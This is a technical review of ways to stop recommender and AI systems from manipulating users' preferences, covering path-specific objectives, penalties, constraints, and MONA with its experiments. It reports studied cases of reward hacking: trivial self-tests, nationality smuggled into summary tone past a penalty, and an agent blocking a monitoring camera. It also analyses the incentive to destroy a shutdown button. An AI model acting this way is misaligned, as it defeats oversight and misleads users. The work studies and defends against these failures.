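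A random recommender is easy to simulate, and Farquhar and colleagues used one as the trusted policy in their simulation. But random content can change people too. Suppose a third of the articles available to the three-article feed are outrage articles, and the designer works out the default from the start of the session. The default user then has a 1/3 chance of being agitated by the second article and a 5/9 chance by the third. Averaging the click rates over the two moods gives these scores:

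| | Neutral article | Outrage article |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.63 |

When the default was neutral articles, the best plan was to show three neutral articles. The best plan is now to show one neutral article followed by two outrage articles, which agitates the real user.

### The system's own expected behaviour

The default can also be whatever the system itself is likely to do. Jessica Taylor's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* turns Chris Olah's idea into a rule of this kind. Let $B$ be the channel to ignore, such as a shutdown button, and $C$ the outcome that determines the reward $U(C)$. The system expects to draw its action from a probability distribution $d$, and it scores an alternative distribution $d'$ by

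$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\left[U(C)\right],\qquad B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\quad C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B))$$

where $A$ is drawn from $d$ and $A'$ from $d'$. The expected action sets the button and the alternative sets everything else. The rule accepts $d$ only if no alternative scores higher than $d$ itself.

In Taylor's example, the system is rewarded for paperclips if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. It has four possible actions:

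| Action | What happens to the button | Reward if pressed | Reward if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | people press it | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | not pressed | 0 | 9 |

Let $p$ be the probability of a press under the system's expected behaviour. Shutting down scores $10p$, pressing the button scores $5p$, making 10 paperclips scores $10(1-p)$ and destroying the button scores $9(1-p)$. If $p$ is below one half, making 10 paperclips scores highest, but a system that expects to do that must also expect people to press the button, so $p$ would be 1. If $p$ is above one half, shutting down scores highest, but then nobody presses the button, so $p$ would be 0. No single action is therefore consistent with its own default. The only solution is to shut down or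 make 10 paperclips with equal probability, which makes $p$ one half. Both actions then score 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5.

This system has no reason to press the button or destroy it, which was the aim. But its real reward is always 0, because it either shuts down when nobody presses the button or makes paperclips when somebody does. Destroying the button would have earned a real reward of 9.

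*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a response to Taylor's post, proposes a default that is independent of the agent's policy. The designer fixes the probability of a press in advance. If the default is to shut down, the calculation assumes that nobody presses the button, so the system makes 10 paperclips. If the default is to make 10 paperclips, the system shuts down. The system no longer needs to randomise, but its assumption about the button can be wrong. A reply to the note gives the example of a default that consists of random actions. People would not press the button in response to such actions, so the system would confidently predict that nobody will press it and would not check.

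Another reply describes a loophole in the note's formula, which estimates how good the outcome is likely to be when the button is *observed* in each state, then weights each estimate by that state's default probability. The system could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. An unpressed button would then prove that the system had won, and the formula would give winning the full default probability of an unpressed button, however unlikely the win was. Olah and Taylor's rule avoids the problem because it sets the button by intervention, and forcing the button to stay unpressed does not affect whether the system wins the lottery.

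Olah and Taylor's rule gives a sensible answer for the three-article feed without randomising. In any plan that includes outrage, the first outrage article reaches a user who is still calm and would click more on a neutral one, so only the plan of three neutral articles is consistent with its own default. But a default based on the system's own behaviour changes whenever training changes the policy, so it does not meet Farquhar and colleagues' second condition.

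### Scoring by earlier or uninfluenced preferences

Carroll and colleagues study defaults for systems that try to satisfy people instead of collecting clicks. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the value that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would place on the system's action at step $t$ and its result. The *initial-reward* objective uses the person's state at the start to evaluate every step:

$$J_{\text{initial}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0(\theta_0)+r_1(\theta_0)+\dots+r_{H-1}(\theta_0)\right]$$

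The *natural-shifts* objective uses the states the person would have passed through if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

$$J_{\text{natural}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\bar r_0+\bar r_1+\dots+\bar r_{H-1}\right],\qquad \bar r_t=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_t(\theta)$$

They apply both to Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He becomes one, or remains one, whenever the system shows him conspiracy content, and returns to his original views whenever it does nothing. His values are:

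| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

If Bob starts with his original views, the system leaves him alone under both objectives. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective gives 100 for every step of conspiracy content and −100 for every step without it, so the system keeps him converted. If he recovered his original views, the system would convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even if the user would have come to question them. Asking people again later may not help, because a converted Bob would say he wants to stay converted.

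Using natural shifts as the baseline can let Bob return to his original views. Over three steps, the converted Bob evaluates only the first step, because without the system he would have returned to his original views by the second. The best plan is to show him conspiracy content once and then stop, which gives a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

A weakness of the natural-shifts objective is that it averages over background noise, which the path-specific objective holds fixed for each user. Suppose half the users of the three-article feed quarrel with someone after the first article and are agitated when they see the second, and the default feed is neutral. The natural-shifts objective scores clicks as if every user had a 50% chance of being agitated from then on. Outrage scores 0.6 and a neutral article 0.35, so the feed shows outrage even to users who had no quarrel. The path-specific objective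 compares each user with a version of themselves who had the same quarrel or the same quiet day, so calm users get neutral articles.

Scoring by earlier preferences can also reward changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He never pursues it on his own, but his AI assistant can motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and his reward falls to −10 at every step. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, because that is what Derek wanted at the start. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

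Derek's unhappiness is a side effect of giving his earlier self what he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it. A path-specific objective that treated his attitude to poetry as delicate would therefore encourage him too. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable, but say that readers may disagree. Helping Derek to start seems defensible, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, but encouraging him for years after he has come to hate it is much harder to defend.

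In another of their examples, the assistant does gain by changing what someone wants. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, and the initial-reward objective rises from −1 to 0, although the anxious Charlie would rate his situation at −5.

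The initial-reward objective scores the result by Charlie's original aim but lets his new aim affect how much he drinks. A path-specific objective with his aim as the delicate state would use the original aim for both. In that calculation he would still drink one unit, so the assistant would gain nothing by frightening him.

### A default fixed once or reset at every decision

A designer can fix the default at the start, so that every later step uses the user as they would have developed from that point without the system, or reset it at each decision, starting from the user as they are at that time. A reset default adapts to events in the user's life and needs only a short forecast, but it also treats the system's past effects on the user as given.

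Suppose a feed's articles range from level 0, which is mild, to level 10, which is extreme, and the user's taste starts at level 0. The user clicks on articles one level above their taste at a rate of 0.6, on articles at their level at 0.5, and on all others at 0.1. Any article above their level raises their taste to match it. The trusted feed shows only level-0 articles. After ten articles, the results are:

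| Default | Articles shown | User's final level | Real expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | level 1 every time | 1 | 5.1 |
| Reset after five articles | level 1 five times, then level 2 five times | 2 | 5.2 |
| Reset at every article | levels 1 to 10 in order | 10 | 6.0 |

With a fixed default, the feed keeps choosing articles for a level-0 user. If the default is instead reset at every article, each choice moves the user up one level, and the feed gets no credit for the change. The user still ends up at level 10, as they would with an ordinary click-maximiser.

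Resetting also undoes the improvement that natural shifts offered Bob. After the system has shown him conspiracy content once, he is still a conspiracy theorist at the next decision. The system then makes the same plan again, to show the content once more and then stop, so it never stops. Carroll and colleagues get the same result in their own analysis of replanning, where the system keeps an already converted Bob converted.

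Farquhar and colleagues use both kinds of default. Their general definition starts from the user's present state at each decision, but one version of their recommender simulation holds preferences at their original values throughout. A company can switch from one kind to the other without noticing. For example, if it retrains a frozen preference model every month to keep it current, it resets the default every month.

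Research on impact measures, the penalties from the previous section, gives one reason to reset the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe a system that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one where the system never acted, the intact vase counts as a deviation. The system can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Resetting the comparison at every step removes this incentive.

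A path-specific objective does not need a reset for this purpose, because it never rewards the system for bringing the real user closer to the default. Resetting also has a drawback when used in penalties. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that step-by-step resets also remove the incentive to undo an effect when doing so is desirable, for example to prevent delayed harm.

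*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an AI system's effects, suggests that comparing over a limited window may be a reasonable middle ground. In the example with levels, resetting every five articles slows the drift, but the user still moves up one level per window. For a user who spends years on a platform, the window would have to be very long to make much difference.

### What "natural" leaves in

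Carroll and colleagues call the way a person would change without the system their "natural reward evolution". They do not assume that this change is good, and they accept that a system with their objective will not try to help people improve beyond it. Friends, advertisers and rival feeds also shape how a person changes without the system. If a rival app has agitated someone, a path-specific feed will serve them outrage, as it did after the argument with a colleague.

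Two such feeds can keep a person agitated even though neither feed's objective rewards it for doing so. Suppose agitation wears off overnight unless at least one feed has shown the user outrage that day, and the user starts out agitated. Each company's default assumes that its own feed shows neutral articles while the other feed does what the company expects. If each company expects the other's feed to show outrage, the user is agitated in both defaults, so both feeds score outrage at 0.9 and neutral articles at 0.2. Both feeds then show outrage, as the companies expected. If one company ran both feeds and fixed a neutral default for the pair at the start, the user in that default would be calm from the second day, and both feeds would switch to neutral articles.

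The choice is even harder for long-term users. Consider a woman of 23 who joined a platform at 13. A snapshot of her today includes ten years of the platform's influence, and one from when she joined describes a child. The designer could try to simulate the missing decade, but without the platform she might have had different friends and a different job, and there is no record of that life to check the simulation against. Asking her does not settle this either, because the platform may have shaped her answer.

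## Penalties, constraints and short planning horizons

A path-specific objective scores an action as if it had left the user unchanged. Designers can also reduce influence by penalizing the system when the user changes, forbidding it from changing the user at all, or shortening its planning horizon so that it ignores the later rewards that make changing the user worthwhile. Penalties and constraints still require the designer to choose a default against which to measure change. A short horizon needs no default and is much easier to build.

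### Penalising changes in preferences

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that a platform should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it, and then train the recommender to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe.

The estimate comes from a neural network that learns from past sessions. The network reads a user's history and gives a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. A fixed rule turns preferences into choices, giving a higher probability to items that match them. If $s_t$ is the list of items at step $t$, $x_t$ the item the user chose and $u$ a set of preferences, the predicted choice is

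$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t+1},x_{0:t})=\sum_{u}P(x_{t+1}\mid u,s_{t+1})\,P(u\mid s_{0:t},x_{0:t})$$

Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer uses it to pick a list for the modelled user, samples the user's choice, adds the list and the choice to the history, and repeats.

Carroll and colleagues then name some "safe shifts", meaning ways of developing that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is for the user to keep their initial preferences. Another is for the user to develop as they would with access to all content and the ability to take it in. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so a recommender that picks items at random stands in for this ideal. The distance from a safe shift is

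$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

This is large when users choose items that they value now but would not have valued under the safe preferences. The training objective adds up three valuations of the same chosen items:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t x_t^{\top}u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^{\top}u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

The first term is ordinary engagement, the second uses the user's initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues gave all three equal weight. Apart from a constant factor, their sum equals engagement minus a third of each distance.

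### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users all start in roughly the same part of the circle and drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. In two other regions, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers trained the user model on 7,500 simulated trajectories of ten steps each and checked it on another 2,500.

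The next table shows recommenders trained and scored on the simulated users themselves, without the learned model:

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

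Without a penalty, long-run training moved most users into one region of the circle. The items they then chose had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because penalised training maximises the same three terms that make up the sum. The effect on engagement is easier to interpret. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, to less than the one-step recommender got with no penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a platform that earns money from engagement would probably disagree.

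Real platforms would have to train and evaluate with the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-run recommenders that way, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while the model's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the harmful one, trained without the penalty, was more than twice its true value. Such a model could help a platform choose between recommenders, but using it to decide whether a single recommender is safe enough to release would be risky.

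### The incentive that a penalty leaves

A penalty weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, because the objective still contains ordinary engagement. In the three-article feed, suppose the score is the actual number of clicks plus ν times the number a calm user would have made. Three outrage articles score 2.1 + 0.9ν and three neutral ones score 1.5 + 1.5ν, so the feed shows neutral articles only if ν exceeds 1. With ten articles, ν has to exceed 1.7, because the feed has more time to benefit from an agitated user. A weight that protects people in short sessions can therefore fail in long ones. The path-specific objective needs no such weight, because it leaves out the clicks that come from agitation.

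The penalty terms, like impact measures, also give the system a reason to keep users' preferences from changing. If someone who used to love football stops choosing football articles, the recommender scores lower by their initial preferences, so it gains by keeping them interested in football. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained only to stay close to initial preferences has this problem, and they combine several terms partly to hedge against such faults.

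### Forbidding any departure

A constraint does not let the system trade influence for engagement. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define an objective that maximises reward by the user's current standards, but only among policies that leave the user's development as it would have been:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

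As before, $\theta_t$ is the user state, $r_t(\theta_t)$ is the value that a person in that state places on what the system does, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Since the system cannot alter the user's standards, it can safely use the current ones and does not need a frozen model that goes out of date.

The rule is hard to satisfy because its two sides must be exactly equal. If the user state includes everything a person believes and feels, almost any useful action breaks the rule. A feed that reports a flood changes what its readers believe, and a joke changes their mood. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective. In Bob's case, a system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and showing him conspiracy content always changes his state, so the system can never show him any.

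A designer can loosen the constraint by describing the user more coarsely. If the state records only whether someone is calm or agitated, the feed may show any article that doesn't agitate anyone. But it may also change anything about the user that the description omits.

Even an exact match can miss influence on individual users, because the constraint compares probabilities rather than each user's outcome. It would permit the feed described earlier, which reversed every undecided voter's outcome but left the probability of each outcome at one half.

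Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}r_t(\theta)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_{t}r_t(\theta)\right]\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

The rule permits fewer actions the more the versions of a person disagree. It could allow a language course if both the beginner and the fluent speaker they might become are glad of it. With Bob, it again permits only inaction, because his original self objects to any conspiracy content, whatever the converted Bob thinks.

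### How the horizon affects influence

Researchers disagree about whether short horizons prevent influence. Krueger and colleagues recommended them, but others have found influence incentives with a one-step horizon, and some influence disappears when the horizon gets longer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

First, a short planning horizon limits what a system can learn to do. Suppose a plan to talk someone out of a long-held belief takes twenty conversations. A system whose training counts only five conversations cannot carry out the plan during training, so it cannot learn it as a plan.

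Changing a person usually lowers reward at first, and a longer horizon also gives the system more time to gain from the change. In the three-article feed, opening with outrage loses 0.2 clicks, but the second article more than makes up for the loss, so influencing the user already raises total reward with a horizon of two.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple class of problems. The person has two possible states, original and influenced, the effects of actions are certain, and the change is permanent. If the system can get a higher average reward per step from the influenced person than it could ever get from the original one, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The reason is that the cost of bringing about the change is finite, while the gain grows with every further step. If the cost is $c$ and the gain per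 later step is $g$, influence pays when

$$g\,(H-1)>c$$

A gain of 0.01 clicks per article can be enough for the feed to agitate users. If agitated users clicked on outrage articles at a rate of 0.51, compared with 0.5 for calm users and neutral articles, the feed would agitate the user in any session of 22 articles or more.

The theorem assumes that later rewards count in full and that the influence never wears off. If the influence wears off overnight, the system has to give up reward every day to renew it, and a longer horizon may never make that worthwhile.

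### When a one-step horizon is worse

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon also includes the negative effects of influence in the score. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A one-step system chooses clickbait every time, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

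The following click rates are invented, but they show how this works:

| | Honest headline | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Disillusioned reader | 0.2 | 0.3 |

One clickbait headline permanently disillusions a trusting reader. A feed that maximizes only the next click shows clickbait throughout and gets an expected 0.9 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.6 clicks from ten articles. A feed that plans for the whole session gets 5.4 by showing nine honest headlines first and saving clickbait for the end, when there are no later clicks to lose.

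The one-step feed has no incentive to disillusion users. It does so as a side effect of optimizing for the next click, because its score doesn't include later clicks.

A path-specific feed can make the same mistake. If the designer treats the reader's trust as delicate and uses honest headlines as the default, the score is calculated as if the reader stayed trusting. Clickbait then scores 0.9 every time, and the feed never stops showing it. Cutting the path through the user removes the penalties for harming people as well as the rewards. The designer could instead treat trust as part of the robust state, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty to a platform. The feed would then protect the reader's trust, but it would also have an incentive to win trust by any means that works.

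### One-step and path-specific agents

The path-specific score of an action $a$ has an immediate part and a later part:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_t(a)\right]+\sum_{k>t}\mathbb{E}\left[R_k\!\left(S_k(a),\,Z_k(\bar a)\right)\right]$$

The later robust states $S_k$ depend on the action, while the later user states $Z_k$ come from the default $\bar a$. If the action affects later rewards only by changing the user, the second part is the same for every candidate action. The path-specific agent then chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, as a one-step agent would.

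This assumes that the default starts from the user's present state at every decision. If the designer instead fixes the default at the start of the session, a one-step feed and a path-specific feed can behave differently. In the earlier example with articles from level 0 to level 10, the one-step feed leads the user to level 10, while the path-specific feed with a fixed default stays at level 1.

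A short planning horizon and a path-specific objective can also differ within a single step, as when a post angers a reader, who likes it because of that anger. A one-step agent gets credit for the like, so it still has an incentive to provoke anger. A path-specific objective can leave out the effect of the anger if the designer includes the reader's condition after reading in the delicate part of the state.

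Only the path-specific agent can plan for an action's later benefits when they don't depend on the action's effect on the user, as in the earlier example of asking which language the user prefers to read. The next table compares all the approaches on this example and on the original and clickbait feeds. The penalty has a weight of 2, and doing nothing means showing neutral articles or honest headlines.

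| Objective | Original feed | Clickbait feed | Feed with language question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total clicks | outrage | honest until the last article | outrage |
| Next click only | neutral | clickbait | neutral, never asks |
| Total clicks with penalty | neutral | clickbait | asks, then neutral |
| Total clicks with constraint | neutral | honest until the last article | asks, then neutral |
| Path-specific | neutral | clickbait | asks, then neutral |

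The constraint does best in these examples because each one describes the user with a single binary state and includes a harmless action that scores well. With a fuller description of the user, the constraint would usually permit much less.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A one-step system could still ask the language question if someone rewarded it for asking. This is the idea behind a training method from Google DeepMind, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The system maximises only the reward for its present action, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

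$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. If the overseer of the three-article feed expects the language question to bring 0.3 extra clicks from each of two later articles, they can give the question an approval of 0.6, which is enough to beat the 0.5 clicks from a neutral article. An overseer can also give clickbait a lower approval.

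The overseer has to judge the action by the results they expect, without looking at the actual results. In a blog post about the method, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out per-step rewards that a designer has derived from outcomes. Pinterest's rewards for behaviour that predicts return visits are roughly of this kind. A system trained on them could appear to plan only one step ahead and still learn to do whatever makes people come back.

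MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. User tampering is one example. Farquhar and colleagues use the same graphical criterion as the path-specific proof to show that the system has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, though it does have one on the present approval.

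Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each of the two language-model settings, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA system got a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

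In the second setting, the model first summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

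The ordinary system scored higher than that while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, more negatively than Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary system's performance dropped sharply. The MONA system scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

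The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box, push both boxes in and be rewarded twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. MONA also trained the habit out of an agent that already blocked the camera at the start of training, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

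These experiments concern cheating on a task, and none involved a person whose preferences could change. They support the claim that cutting the link between later rewards and earlier actions stops strategies that depend on that link. A feed's strategy of agitating its users also depends on it. The effects of intermediate horizons are less predictable. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91, the best possible total, and a two-step agent earns −91.

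### Later tests and the quality of approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined where the approval comes from. In the result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released, an ordinary neural-network agent blocked the camera and cheated 91.5 percent of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath did not repeat the training behind these figures.

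That MONA agent was trained with perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced that approval with simple statistical models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and tried most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

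Approval that predicts future reward more accurately can also bring the original problem back. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval perfectly predicts the future reward obtainable under the best policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the ordinary long-run objective. In the three-article feed, approval from such an overseer would lead the system to open with outrage, as an ordinary optimiser does. MONA protects users only if the overseer disapproves of agitating them. Somebody must therefore still judge which changes in a person are good, a judgement that path-specific objectives are designed to avoid.

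### Approval from a person the system can influence

If the system can influence the person who approves its actions, it still has some incentive to do so. Current approval counts in the objective, so the system gains by making an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when each conversation contained only one reply.

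The risk is greatest when the user is also the overseer. A chatbot's reply can change what the user believes, and the new belief can raise the rating they give. This happens within one step, so the designer can shorten the horizon further only by dividing the reply into smaller steps and having someone judge each part before it takes effect.

In one of the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate copy of the language model, which was no longer being trained, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The system soon learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because the tone swayed the copy's decision. A person who reads a summary and acts on it is in much the same position as the copy. If the approval depends on what they do next, the system is rewarded for influencing them even with a horizon of one.

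MONA removes the incentive to influence the overseer's later ratings. If a reply makes the overseer more trusting, and they give higher ratings next week as a result, training does not credit the reply for those ratings. The amount of protection depends on the size of a step. If a designer treats a whole conversation as one step and collects a rating at the end, training rewards the system for changing the user during the conversation in any way that raises the rating.

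## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific objective gives a system no incentive to change its users, but what the system shows them may still change them. Whether this does harm depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A user's state is stable if actions that are not aimed at changing it are unlikely to have bad effects on it.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box. The box opens easily for someone who presses the right spots, but it stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also borrow computing's distinction between safety, which is protection against accidents, and security, which is protection against attackers. A website that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files protects against accidents but not attackers, while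 a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives are meant for states that are safe in this sense but not secure.

The case for using such an objective has three steps:

1. Deliberate action on the user state can easily do harm.
2. The objective removes the incentive for deliberate action.
3. Any other action is unlikely to do harm.

The proof about causal graphs establishes only step 2. Step 3, stability, is a claim about people, so no change to the reward can make it true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that decoupled approval, counterfactual reward and frozen preference models need the same assumption, and that earlier work had not acknowledged this.

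One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result proves that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. If a state is manipulable, some sequence of actions would harm it, and a system might carry out that sequence for an unrelated reason. No manipulable state is therefore stable under every possible behaviour. A designer can show at most that the behaviour a particular system is likely to produce rarely does harm, which is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

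Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for machinery that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for states that already withstand competing pressures. They suggest political preferences as an example of such states, since most people can think critically despite being influenced in many directions. The puzzle-box comparison is generous to recommenders, however, because it involves random fumbling. A feed that matches articles to a person's tastes pushes them in the same direction repeatedly, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

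Checking for stability also requires someone to say which side effects are bad. Path-specific objectives were attractive partly because designers could train a system without ranking people's preferences and opinions, but they still need at least a rough ranking to judge whether the result is safe.

### When calm users already prefer outrage

The three-article feed becomes unstable if, as in an earlier variant, calm users click on outrage articles at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.3:

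| Articles shown | Actual expected clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| neutral, neutral, neutral | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| outrage, outrage, outrage | 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.4 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 |

The path-specific agent now shows outrage three times, because that scores 1.8 and the alternative scores 1.5. This agitates the user as a side effect, but the user still gets the same session that an ordinary click-maximiser would have produced.

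Let $p$ be the rate at which a calm user clicks on outrage. Three outrage articles get $p+1.8$ actual clicks and three neutral ones get 1.5, so an ordinary optimiser selects outrage whatever $p$ is. The path-specific score for the outrage articles is $3p$, which exceeds 1.5 only if $p$ is above 0.5. The objective therefore protects only people who would rather read neutral articles while calm. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users, an ordinary feed would agitate all of them and a path-specific feed would agitate half. The difference between the feeds would be small on a platform that mostly attracts people who enjoy outrage.

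Farquhar and colleagues give a political example of this problem. The content that someone finds most interesting, given their current worldview, may also radicalise them. A system rewarded for clicks then has a reason to show that content, though not a reason to radicalise anyone. The broader definition of an impact incentive covers such cases, but a path-specific objective does not address them. Farquhar and colleagues call them "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work.

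### Acting as if the incentive were still there

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious objection in 2021. They argue that a system can learn to act as if it were manipulating users' opinions, even after the designer has removed the incentive, when those opinions share information with the reward, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. Farquhar and colleagues connect this objection with the problem of stability.

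One criticism concerns the recommender diagram by Carey and colleagues, in which the system is rewarded for the clicks a user would have made with their original opinions. To calculate this reward, the system must change one thing about the user and hold everything else constant. But a post may change several things about a user at once, so the records contain no user for whom only one thing changed.

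The three-article feed can illustrate the argument. Return to the original click rates, and suppose that the outrage articles all belong to one running story. Reading one of them leaves the user both agitated and familiar with the story. The designer treats mood as delicate and familiarity as robust. The platform's records then cover only two of the three cases that matter:

| User | Click rate on outrage |
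|---|---|
| Calm, new to the story | 0.3 |
| Agitated, familiar with the story | 0.9 |
| Calm, familiar with the story | never observed |

The path-specific score for a second outrage article depends on the missing number, the value for a calm user who already knows the story. One model of the data attributes the rise from 0.3 to 0.9 entirely to mood, so it predicts 0.3 for this user, and the feed shows neutral articles. Another model fits the records equally well but attributes the rise entirely to familiarity, so it predicts 0.9. Three outrage articles then score 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1, the same total an ordinary optimiser would calculate, and the feed agitates the user just as it would have under its original objective. It also does so for any other prediction above 0.6.

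More data might not solve the problem, because the few users among millions who know the story and are still calm may be unusual people. A journalist who follows every such story for work might stay calm and click on every article about it, and the feed would then select content for everyone else based on the journalist's clicks. Armstrong and Gorman therefore expect the system's behaviour to be hard to predict in such cases.

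In reply, the diagram's authors conceded that an agent may influence a variable on which it has no control incentive, as a side effect of pursuing something else, and that this is especially likely when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. They defended the concept as a description of the agent's instrumental goals, meaning the things it controls in order to get its reward. To make this clearer, they renamed it "instrumental control incentive", the term that Everitt and colleagues use in their 2021 paper. Armstrong answered that "side effect" understates the danger, since the system can learn to behave just as a deliberate manipulator would.

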